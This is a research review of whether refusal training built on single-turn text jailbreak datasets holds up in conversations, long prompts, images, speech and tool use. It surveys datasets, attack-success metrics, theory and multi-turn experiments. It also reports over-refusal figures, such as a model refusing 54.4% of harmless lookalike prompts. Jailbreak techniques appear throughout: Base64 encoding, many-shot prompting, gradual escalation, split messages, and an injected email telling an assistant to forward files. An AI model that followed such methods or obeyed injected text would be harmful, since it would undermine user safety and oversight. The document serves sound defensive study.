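# How well safety training on single-turn text attacks carries over to conversations, long prompts, images, audio and tools

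## What single-turn text attack datasets contain and leave out

Companies that offer a large language model to the public as a chat assistant usually train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into other people's computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. Researchers and companies collect jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests in datasets, which they use to train and test models.

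Much of the public data is single-turn text, in which each record is one written prompt, usually with a label or a model's reply. People now hold long conversations with models, give them book-length documents, send them pictures, speak to them, and let them operate other software, none of which fits this format. A surface is any route by which input reaches a model. Safe behaviour carries over to a surface if the model behaves safely there even though its safety training included no examples from that surface.

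### How developers train on attacks

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means further training an already capable model on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version, the developer pairs each harmful prompt with a written refusal and trains the model until a refusal becomes its likely response. Another version uses comparisons between replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had people attack a chat model and choose the more harmful of two possible replies at every turn. The team trained a second model to predict those choices, then used its scores as the reward when training chat models by reinforcement learning.

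Adversarial training uses attacks paired with the response the developer wants. The attacks can come from a fixed list, or the developer can keep producing new ones as the model changes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *HarmBench*, using an automated attack that kept revising a pool of 180 prompts against the model in training. The training objective lowered the probability of the compliant answer the attack was designed to produce, raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and rewarded ordinary conversation so that the model stayed useful. The attack used in training succeeded against the finished model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that had been among the most robust. The gain was smaller against attacks that worked differently. All of those attacks were text, so training can fail to carry over fully even from one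 kind of text attack to another.

Training of this kind can also cause over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A test made only of attacks can't detect this, because a model that declined everything would look perfectly safe. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on general instructions and 200,000 safety examples, half of them harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The resulting model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Jailbreaks kept out of training succeeded against it 1.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a model trained without refusal examples. When the safety examples included only the harmful half, jailbreaks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the model refused 54.4% of the harmless lookalikes.

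Many released systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that is itself a language model and sorts both users' prompts and the assistant's responses by a list of risk categories. Attack datasets are also useful for building such classifiers, and Ganguli and colleagues listed this among the intended uses of their data. Guard models make it harder to tell how well safety training carries over, because either the main model or the guard may have stopped an attack that fails on a finished product, and a guard that accepts only text cannot inspect images.

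### Four public corpora

| Corpus | Size | Origin | What one record holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team data (2022) | 38,961 attacks | Crowdworkers in conversation with chat models | Full transcript, the attacker's rating of success, details of the model, automatic harmlessness scores |
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 requests | Released with research on automated attacks | One short written instruction |
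| HarmBench (2024) | 510 requests | Researchers working from AI companies' usage policies | A request and its categories, in some cases with a passage of text or an image |
| WildJailbreak (2024) | About 262,000 pairs | Language models, drawing on real chat logs | A prompt of one of four types and a reply |

The Anthropic data, the oldest of the four, is an exception to the single-turn pattern. Its 324 crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, most of them one to four turns long, and the transcripts include the assistant's replies. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data is less varied than the total suggests. The replies come from models of 2021 and 2022, so training on the transcripts shows a new model how attackers followed up on another model's replies, which limits what it can learn about conversation.

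AdvBench, released with Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains only 520 requests. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that they reused no dataset more than AdvBench. Many of its requests are nearly the same, so a model that refuses all 520 has passed far fewer than 520 separate tests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured this similarity and judged over 45% of the entries near-identical. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

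HarmBench is more varied by design. It has 200 plain one-line requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage, and 110 that come with an image. So this corpus, too, is only partly single-turn text. The entries in AdvBench and HarmBench are requests, and a tester then applies an attack to them. This separation lets a tester type the same request, speak it or spread it over a conversation, and see what changes.

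WildJailbreak is mainly a training set. It contains roughly 50,000 direct harmful requests, as many harmless ones that resemble them, 83,000 harmful requests written as jailbreaks and 79,000 harmless requests that imitate jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrote the direct requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. The jailbreak tactics come from real users' single-turn conversations in two large public logs of chatbot use, so the dataset leaves out anything those users tried over several messages.

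### Why old corpora end up in new models

Developers can reuse harmful prompts written for older models. For example, they can pair a prompt from 2022 with a new refusal and train a 2026 model on it, which is much cheaper than paying people to write new attacks. *LLM360 K2 (2025)*, which documents the making of an open 65-billion-parameter model, describes a typical case. Six expert annotators wrote about 1,200 entries for the model's safety training, and the developers then added existing public datasets, one of which had 10,166 entries.

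Scarcity also encourages developers to reuse old datasets. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets on language-model safety and found that 77.8% were intended only for evaluation. Only six consisted of model interactions written as good examples for training. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their own safety training data private. Of the datasets released in 2024, 57.6% took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 23.3% the year before. Even *MultiBreak*, a collection of attack conversations by Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), started partly from nine single-turn datasets. Reusing old datasets can also help in testing, because a developer who wants to compare a new model with an old one needs the same questions for both.

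Reusing older safety datasets does not reliably make a model safer. In one comparison, *WildTeaming at Scale* fine-tuned a model on a mix of three older public safety datasets. The success rate of a family of well-known jailbreak templates, which the mix covered, fell from 66.0% to 27.3%. But direct harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a model trained without refusal examples. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that two of the datasets were built to show which of two replies is better, and the better reply can still be a poor one to imitate.

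### What one prompt and one label cannot record

Single-turn datasets most obviously leave out the model's own earlier replies. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages and bases each new message on the model's last reply. Each message may look harmless on its own, and by the end the model is continuing a text that it partly wrote.

Most entries in these datasets are a sentence or a paragraph long, although the format allows entries of hundreds of pages. Models now accept prompts long enough for many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of a compliant assistant before making the real request.

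Text datasets cannot hold images or sound. A picture can show the words of a request, show the object that an innocent-looking question refers to, or contain small pixel changes that people would not notice. Speech includes voice, accent, pace and background noise, which a written transcript leaves out. A model may handle such input competently even though its safety training did not cover it, which researchers call mismatched generalisation.

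A corpus record also has no field for who wrote each part of the prompt and treats all of it as the user's text. An assistant that searches the web or reads email takes in text by many authors, and a tool's output may contain sentences that look just like instructions.

Finally, the outputs in these datasets are prose. A model connected to tools can also produce a tool call, a structured command that makes outside software act, such as by sending a message or deleting a file. The model could in principle write a refusal and issue the command anyway, and a label on the prompt would not record that.

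Datasets now exist for most of these surfaces, but they are mainly tests. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) lists a set of 28,000 image-and-text attacks, and Song and colleagues report 10,389 attack conversations in their collection. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) notes that large-scale open training data is still lacking for conversations that include images. Developers who rely on public data can therefore detect a model's failures on a new surface more easily than they can fix them.

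### Misusing users and third-party attackers

A user who wants something harmful may send the request in another form, such as by reading it aloud. The person and purpose are the same as with a typed request, so the right response is also the same. In this case, safety training carries over if the model recognises a familiar request in its new form.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for a user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise her email, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward her files to a stranger. The wording may be harmless, since people ask assistants to forward files every day, but the instruction is an attack because of who wrote it. Refusing the user would also be a failure, because she has done nothing wrong. The assistant should finish the summary and ignore the instruction,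 and a dataset of harmful requests paired with refusals contains no examples of that.

Test sets for models with tools reflect this difference. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes AgentHarm as a set of harmful tasks that involve tools, and AgentDojo as a combination of injection attacks and ordinary tasks that the model should still complete. Both kinds of attack can use the same type of input. A user may upload an image to disguise a request, or an assistant may come across an image that someone else has placed on a web page to attack it. Good results on the uploaded image are weak evidence about how the model will handle the one on the web page.

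### Attack success rate

Nearly all the experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge rules that the model complied. For *N* attempts,

ASR = (1/*N*) × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ), with *n* = *N*,

where each *c* is 1 if the judge counts that attempt as a success and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions.

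The choice of judge can considerably change an attack's measured success rate. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges over the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one text attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable, another the newer, and a human annotator saw little difference. Because there was only one annotator, those labels are a reference point rather than ground truth. The spread can be wider where attacks mostly work. After the researchers disabled the refusal mechanism inside the newer model, the measured success rate ranged from 65.8% to 97.1% across judges.

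Judges disagree partly over what counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code is faulty. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, which is sensible for testing whether safety training held. Other judges look for text that could plausibly do harm. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from errors, such as a classifier in Wan and colleagues' comparison that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

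The number of permitted attempts can change the rate even more. Song and colleagues report the share of prompts that succeed at least once within *N* trials. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, about 40% of prompts would succeed at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If instead 5% of the prompts always worked and the others never did, the ten-try rate would still be 5%. The single-try rate is 5% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons are flawed because they compare a single-try rate for one attack with a best-of-many rate for another.

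Attack success rates are especially hard to compare between surfaces because an attacker may get more chances on one than on another. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared human conversations with automated single-turn attacks. Up to three people could try each request, for as long as 30 minutes each, and every turn of a conversation gave them another chance. The combined score for the automated attacks counted a request as broken if any of six methods succeeded. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two rates.

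## Theoretical reasons for and against carry-over

Attack success rates can show that safety training worked on one surface and failed on another, but not why. The most widely used explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two ways safety training fails.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some prompts make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text in an unlikely way. Wei and colleagues call it competing objectives when the model's other training then outweighs its training to refuse. They call a second failure mismatched generalisation. It occurs when an input is unlike the safety training data but well within what the model learned in pretraining, the earlier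 and much larger stage of learning to predict text. The model understands the request and answers it because its safety training didn't teach it to refuse requests in that form.

The clearest case of mismatched generalisation in their experiments used Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests and complied with 3% of them. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34% when its reply was also encoded, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. To test competing objectives, the team gave GPT-4 an instruction that discouraged refusals, and it complied with 25% of the requests. When given an instruction with the opposite meaning, it complied with none. With only 32 requests, each one changes these rates by about three percentage points.

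Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve competing objectives, which come from what developers train for, or mismatched generalisation, which can get worse as models learn to read more formats. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Training against one kind of attack also did not protect against others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests.

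All of these tests used typed chat, and the paper left multi-turn conversations as an open question. The tests also could not examine the models' internals, so the two failure modes remained a hypothesis that fitted the results. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described them as a hypothesis two years later. Some later evidence is more direct. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites work that located parts of a model where refusing and continuing the text compete, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques.

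Mismatched generalisation is the natural explanation for failures on images, speech and tool calls, because text corpora leave these out. Competing objectives matter more in conversations and long prompts, where earlier compliant replies, real or invented, make the model likely to comply again. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both ideas to models that accept images.

Long prompts may also weaken the signal that triggers a refusal. *RAPO* (2026) treats a prompt as the average of one harmful idea and *k* harmless ones. If the harmful idea alone gives a refusal score of δ and the harmless ones add nothing, the whole prompt scores

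δ / (*k* + 1).

Averaging one harmful idea with nine harmless ones leaves a tenth of the signal. Real models don't simply average their input and can pick one sentence out of a long document, so this only illustrates how dilution could happen.

Mismatched generalisation can explain almost any failure after it happens, which is a weakness in a theory. To predict a failure, a researcher would have to measure how far a new format is from the safety training data, most of which is private.

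### Safety across linked formats

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, turned carry-over into a property that researchers can test. They start with a link, *M*, which pairs every input in one format with an equivalent input in another. The two must have the same core meaning and be equally harmful. A system is safe over the link if a safe response to either input guarantees a safe response to its partner. If *s*(*x*) is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the condition is

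*s*(*x*) = *s*(*M*(*x*)) for every *x*.

The condition requires only consistency between the two formats, so a model that complied with every harmful request in both would meet it. It is therefore useful only alongside ordinary success rates.

Success rates alone can hide violations. Suppose a tester has 100 linked pairs, and the model fails on five requests only in format A and on five others only in format B. It scores 95% in both formats, which looks like perfect carry-over, but ten pairs break the guarantee. An attacker who can choose the format gets ten of the 100 requests answered. If the model had failed on the same five requests in both formats, it would still score 95% in each, but the attacker would get only five answered.

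Some of those ten disagreements could be chance, since chat models usually generate their replies partly at random. If every reply had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, two runs in format A alone would disagree on about 9.5 requests in 100 (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). A tester therefore has to repeat each format several times before attributing disagreements to the format. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to equivalent wordings of a request.

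This definition is narrower than Wei and colleagues' account because it leaves out attacks that change what the prompt means, as many competing-objectives attacks do. The remaining attacks are easier to study, and Broomfield and colleagues found many that worked in only one of two linked formats. The claim that two versions of an attack are equivalent is easiest to defend when a tester splits the same words over several messages, and harder to defend for captions and transcripts, which lose part of the original.

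### The limit theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training that only makes bad behaviour rare can protect a model against every prompt. They describe the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ produces badly behaved text, *P*₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

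- The weight α is above zero, however small.
- Sentences are scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad source's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt.
- The two sources stay distinguishable. For each new sentence drawn from *P*₋, the logarithm of how much likelier it is under *P*₋ than under *P*₊ averages more than a fixed number β.

A prompt then works like evidence about which source is writing. Each sentence typical of *P*₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by about *e*^β, and enough sentences will outweigh any fixed α. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and that a sufficient length in sentences is

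*n* = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Experiments by Wolf and colleagues on Meta's Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If ln(1/α) is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, *n* is about 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. β was about five times as large in a safety-trained model as in its untrained counterpart, so training may even make those sentences more effective, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

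They also prove a version for conversations, in which the model's own replies count as evidence. A refusal is evidence for *P*₊, so the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to what the model writes. This would make an attack harder in a conversation than in a single long prompt. But the proof assumes that the replies come from the well-behaved source. In real conversations, attackers try to get replies that partly comply, and by the same reasoning those would be evidence for *P*₋.

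The theorem proves that a harmful prompt exists and gives an upper bound on its length, but it doesn't give failure rates for real models or show how often an attacker would find such a prompt. Nobody can separate a real model into the two sources, so Wolf and colleagues used a specially fine-tuned Llama 2 model as a stand-in for the bad one. They tested traits such as agreeableness, which are very different from help with weapons. The scores also cover only the next sentence, so they can't show whether a long answer would be useful to a criminal.

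The larger problem for carry-over is that the theorem applies equally to a single typed prompt, so it gives no reason to expect worse results from speech than from typing. It does predict that longer input helps an attacker, and later experiments on many-shot jailbreaking found that the effect follows a power law. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) studies how changes to a prompt pass through the model and derives a trade-off between safety and usefulness, which also holds under specific conditions.

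### Learning who wrote an instruction

The arguments so far concern requests that are harmful whoever makes them. Indirect prompt injection, named in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), is a different learning problem because the right response depends on who wrote the words. An assistant should obey "send the quarterly figures to Dana" when its user types it, but not when it appears in an email the assistant is summarising.

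Refusal training on single prompts teaches a model to respond to content. If the two cases above were equally common, a classifier given only the sentence could not exceed 50% accuracy, and adding harmful prompts to its training set would not help. Broomfield and colleagues' definition doesn't apply here either, because moving the sentence from the user's message to the email changes whether obeying it is harmful.

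Developers supply the missing information with role markers, special symbols that show whether a block of text comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, analysed how well any method could recover the source from the numbers a model uses to represent text. When trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

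½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error rate of 5%.

The two kinds of text certainly overlap at a model's input, where the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, a word's representation also depends on the surrounding text, including the role markers, so the two kinds could in principle separate completely. Pant and colleagues assume that they don't separate completely. They also argue that a finite training set can't certify correct behaviour for endlessly many ways of encoding the same content. Together these arguments rule out a guarantee of correct behaviour, but a model could still behave correctly almost every time.

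The theorem does not apply to systems that enforce the separation by design, for instance by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks or by letting outside software decide which tool calls to allow. *ASIDE* (2025) partly builds this in by giving instructions and data different representations at the input, which improved separation even without dedicated safety training. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), most current methods are still best-effort heuristics.

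Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether present models use the role markers in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They distinguish a model that recognises where text came from, which should cope with new attacks, from one that has memorised what known attacks look like. To measure the first ability, they placed identical web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct marker, and still scored 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's text, because the style of the writing overrode the label.

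That example was one conversation about gardening, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. The measure of role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, injections succeeded 2% of the time when role confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

### The case for carry-over from shared representations

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, which successive layers transform. If a spoken request and its typed version produce nearly the same activations by the middle layers, the later layers should process them similarly. A model trained to refuse typed requests would then also refuse the spoken versions, even if its safety training included no speech.

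Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found evidence that small open models share internal representations across languages and types of input. They compared sentences with their translations, images with their captions, and sound clips with their labels. In the middle layers, the activations for matching pairs were more alike than those for mismatched pairs. The shared representations also affected what the models did. A change in activations computed from the English words "good" and "bad" shifted the mood of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as one computed from words in those languages. However, a picture's activations can be closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions and still differ too much to trigger the same refusal.

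Refusal seems to be partly shared as well. Researchers can subtract a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gives a "refusal direction". In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed this direction from English prompts. Removing it from the models' activations made them far more likely to comply with harmful requests in the other 13 languages tested, so refusals in those languages depended on it too.

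The unmodified models were still not equally safe in every language. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart outside English. The model had a shared refusal mechanism, but many non-English requests did not trigger it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) adds that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model was poorly aligned, did not work in any language, including the one they were computed from.

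Images provide the strongest counter-evidence. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave three open models harmful images or machine-written captions of them. One of the models, Qwen-VL-Chat, defended successfully against 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the images. Adding vision had left the model's safety on text intact. The researchers traced the gap to the layers where refusals begin, because the activations for an image there did not match those for its caption. When they trained models to bring these activations closer, safety on text carried over to images without any safety training on images. This supports the conditional form of the argument, that refusals carry over if the representations match.

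Results from newer models are similarly mixed. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) strengthened the text-based refusal direction in three recent models and got more refusals for unsafe images than for safe ones at most of the layers. But adding any image, whatever it showed, also moved the activations along that direction, and at one layer of Google's Gemma 3 the method made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average effect of plain coloured images made it much easier to separate safe images from unsafe ones. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related overlap between the text refusal direction and the effect of adding an image in all 15 conditions it tested.

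Sharing representations of meaning across formats also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse what it recognises as harmful. The studies reviewed in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that safety training can act mainly on the first words of a reply. A model could therefore recognise a harmful task and still carry it out through a tool call. Shared representations may also make a model more likely to follow injected instructions, since a command on a web page would look more like a command from the user.

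### Predictions for each surface

The argument from authorship applies only when someone other than the user wrote part of the input, so it appears only in the last row of the table.

| Surface | The two failure modes | Limit theorem | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Weaker safety, as compliant replies invite more compliance | Failure possible, but refusals make it harder | Shared meaning: carry-over if the model combines the messages into one request |
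| Long prompts | Weaker safety, as invented examples compete with refusal | Failure easier as length grows | Shared meaning: carry-over unless harmless text dilutes the signal |
| Images | Weaker safety where training lacked images | No specific prediction | Shared meaning: carry-over where image and text activations match |
| Speech | Weaker safety where training lacked audio | No specific prediction | Shared meaning: carry-over where speech and text activations match |
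| Tool calls | Weaker safety, as training rewarded refusals in prose | No specific prediction | Shared meaning: the model recognises harm, but may still act |
| Instructions in tool outputs | Instruction-following competes with ignoring the text | Failure possible if the text is long enough | Authorship: refusal training on harmful prompts gives little protection |

Carry-over to speech depends partly on the product's design. If a separate program first transcribes the user's words, the model receives ordinary text, and its safety training should carry over except where the transcription is wrong. A model that takes in sound directly has to match speech to text internally.

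The theories also imply different remedies for images and speech. If the problem is missing safety data, developers need harmful examples in each new format. If the problem is mismatched activations, better general training on paired images, sounds and text could extend existing refusals with much less effort. Neither remedy would teach a model to recognize whose instructions it should follow.

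## Experiments on attacks spread over several turns

Theory does not clearly predict how well safety training carries over to conversations, and experiments are hard to interpret because a conversation differs from a single prompt in several ways at once. The request arrives in pieces, the attacker can react to each reply, and every message is another chance to succeed.

### The same words in one message or several

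Broomfield and colleagues isolated the effect of splitting an attack across several messages. They took 4,136 harmful instructions derived from AdvBench, disguised the wording with a substitution cipher, and presented the same content both as a single message and as a series of messages. They also asked for the answer in a cipher, in Welsh or in Tamil, for a total of 24,816 prompts. Because they wrote every message in advance, the attacks could not adapt to the model's replies. Across older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as one message and 24.1% of the time as several.

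The averages are similar, but results for individual attacks differ more. Of the attacks that succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split over several messages, 8.3% worked only as one message, and the other half worked both ways.

Splitting the text did not reliably help the attacker, though. Broomfield and colleagues report results for five models and three forms of answer, and the single message succeeded more often in 11 of the 15 combinations. GPT-4 complied with 58% of the single-message attacks that asked for an answer in Welsh but only 4% of the split versions. Even Claude 3 Opus was more vulnerable to split attacks only when the answer was in cipher, with 21% succeeding compared with 10% of single messages. When the answer was in Tamil, 10% of split attacks succeeded, compared with 36% of single messages.

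Some of these gaps may have little to do with safety, because the automated judge gave a zero both to refusals and to replies that failed to decode the request. The researchers counted any score above zero as a successful attack, so a model that stopped decoding the cipher correctly halfway through a conversation would look safer than it was. The experiment is good evidence that a model's safety depends on the format of a request, but it only weakly supports the claim that conversations are the more dangerous format.

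### Human attackers in 2024

The best-known kind of multi-turn attack is gradual escalation. The attacker starts with questions that look harmless, then builds on the model's answers to move towards the real request. A fixed script doesn't adapt to the model's answers in this way.

In the study that did most to draw attention to multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had human testers attack four defences over several turns, using 240 requests from HarmBench. All four defences were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, with extra training to resist attacks. On the three that the team could test fully, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. The fourth, Cygnet, was a closed product. Its developers had reported that no automated attack worked on it, but the human testers succeeded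 on 70.4% of the requests.

The automated single-turn tests were also a misleading guide to which defence would hold up better against people. Cygnet resisted the tests better than a related defence called RR, but people broke Cygnet more often.

The human side had more people, time, chances and experience, since most of the testers had tested at least three leading models before release. The automated side had an advantage in access, because two of the six attacks could use the model's internal workings, while the people saw only a chat window.

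The study had no group of people limited to attacking with a single message, which is the biggest gap in its design for measuring carry-over. Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% used more than one turn, but testers could take as many turns as they liked, so this doesn't show that they needed them. The study showed that defences with excellent scores on automated single-turn tests could fail against skilled people in a chat window, but not how much of the failure came from the conversation and how much from the testers' skill. Li and colleagues suggested limiting testers to one turn in a future experiment.

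### Newer benchmarks and models

Human testing is expensive, and the Scale AI project produced only 537 successful conversations. Song and colleagues built a much larger collection, MultiBreak, by training language models to write attacks. They tried each conversation on four open models, had automated judges score the results, and kept it if at least three-quarters of the model-judge combinations counted as successes. They then used the kept conversations to train better attackers. The collection covers 2,665 distinct harmful goals, with two to six user messages per conversation. The user messages are fixed in advance, while the model under test writes its own replies.

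On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, these attacks succeeded on the first try 74.8% of the time according to one judge and 80.4% according to another. GPT-5 did better against a new set of 880 attacks that Song and colleagues wrote for stronger models, which succeeded 32.4% and 54.9% of the time according to the same two judges. Because the attacks in these tests were pre-selected, an ordinary attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

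Song and colleagues also compared conversations with single prompts that another attack program wrote for the same harmful goals. The conversations did better, and their lead grew with the number of turns. The gain was 44.8 percentage points in one category of harm. But the conversations had already been selected for success, which biased the comparison in their favor. The researchers also looked for the largest gains in the five categories where single prompts had done worst, and results in some of those categories would probably have improved on any second test.

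A smaller test avoids part of this problem by using 50 harmful goals from outside the collection. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the first try.

| Model tested | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts on all three models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, but longer conversations were not consistently better than shorter ones. The single-prompt rates are rough because they come from only 50 prompts, so a rate of 8% is four prompts. The comparison still favours the conversations, because a program trained to attack wrote them, while the single prompts kept their original wording. That training may explain the gain just as well as the extra turns do.

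Models from 2026 vary widely in how well they resist multi-turn attacks. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran two automated attackers for up to five turns on 159 HarmBench requests. X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and revise an attack together, succeeded on 13.8% of the requests against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 46.5% against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.5% against the older Llama 3.3 70B. The other attacker, ActorBreaker, did worse on every model but also found Luna the hardest of these four and Llama the easiest. Some recent models resist such attacks much better than older ones, but without single-turn rates for the same requests, it is unclear whether the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks has also narrowed.

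### More turns mean more chances

Researchers often attribute the success of multi-turn attacks to the conversation itself. For example, *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn. It suggests that long interactions gradually weaken a model's defences.

Simple repetition could produce a similar gap, just as ten independent tries turn a 5% chance of success into about 40%. In general, if each of *N* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

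1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

At *AutoAdv*'s single-turn success rate of 35%, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time, slightly more often than its five-turn attack did. The single-turn and five-turn rates alone therefore don't show whether the conversations added anything.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. *CoFiBreak* (2026) shows how much this matters. An attacking program wrote multi-turn attacks for HarmBench requests against a small Llama model, and the researchers replayed them unchanged on stronger models. The middle column below applies the formula to the measured one-try rate.

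| Model tested | One try, measured | Ten tries if independent | Ten tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 75.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 67.8% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 99.8% | 89.9% |

All three measured rates are below the formula's prediction, but ten tries quadrupled the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6. The formula therefore can't replace a measured comparison that gives the single-turn attacker as many tries as the multi-turn attacker gets turns.

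*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that when a success at any turn counts, a multi-turn attack should be compared with *N* single-turn attempts, since an attack that does worse than those is weaker than asking again. Its preferred alternative is to score only the last turn, which gives every attack one chance. That makes attacks easier to compare but can understate the danger, since a person who got a harmful answer on turn three could stop there and use it.

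### Attempt budgets and judges

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) helped show the size of this problem in *MT-JailBench*, which tested five published multi-turn attacks under common rules. They first ran each attack with settings close to those of its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then allowed only ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with three judges that had to agree. The table shows the share of 159 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-5.

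| Attack | Original budget and judge | Smaller budget | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
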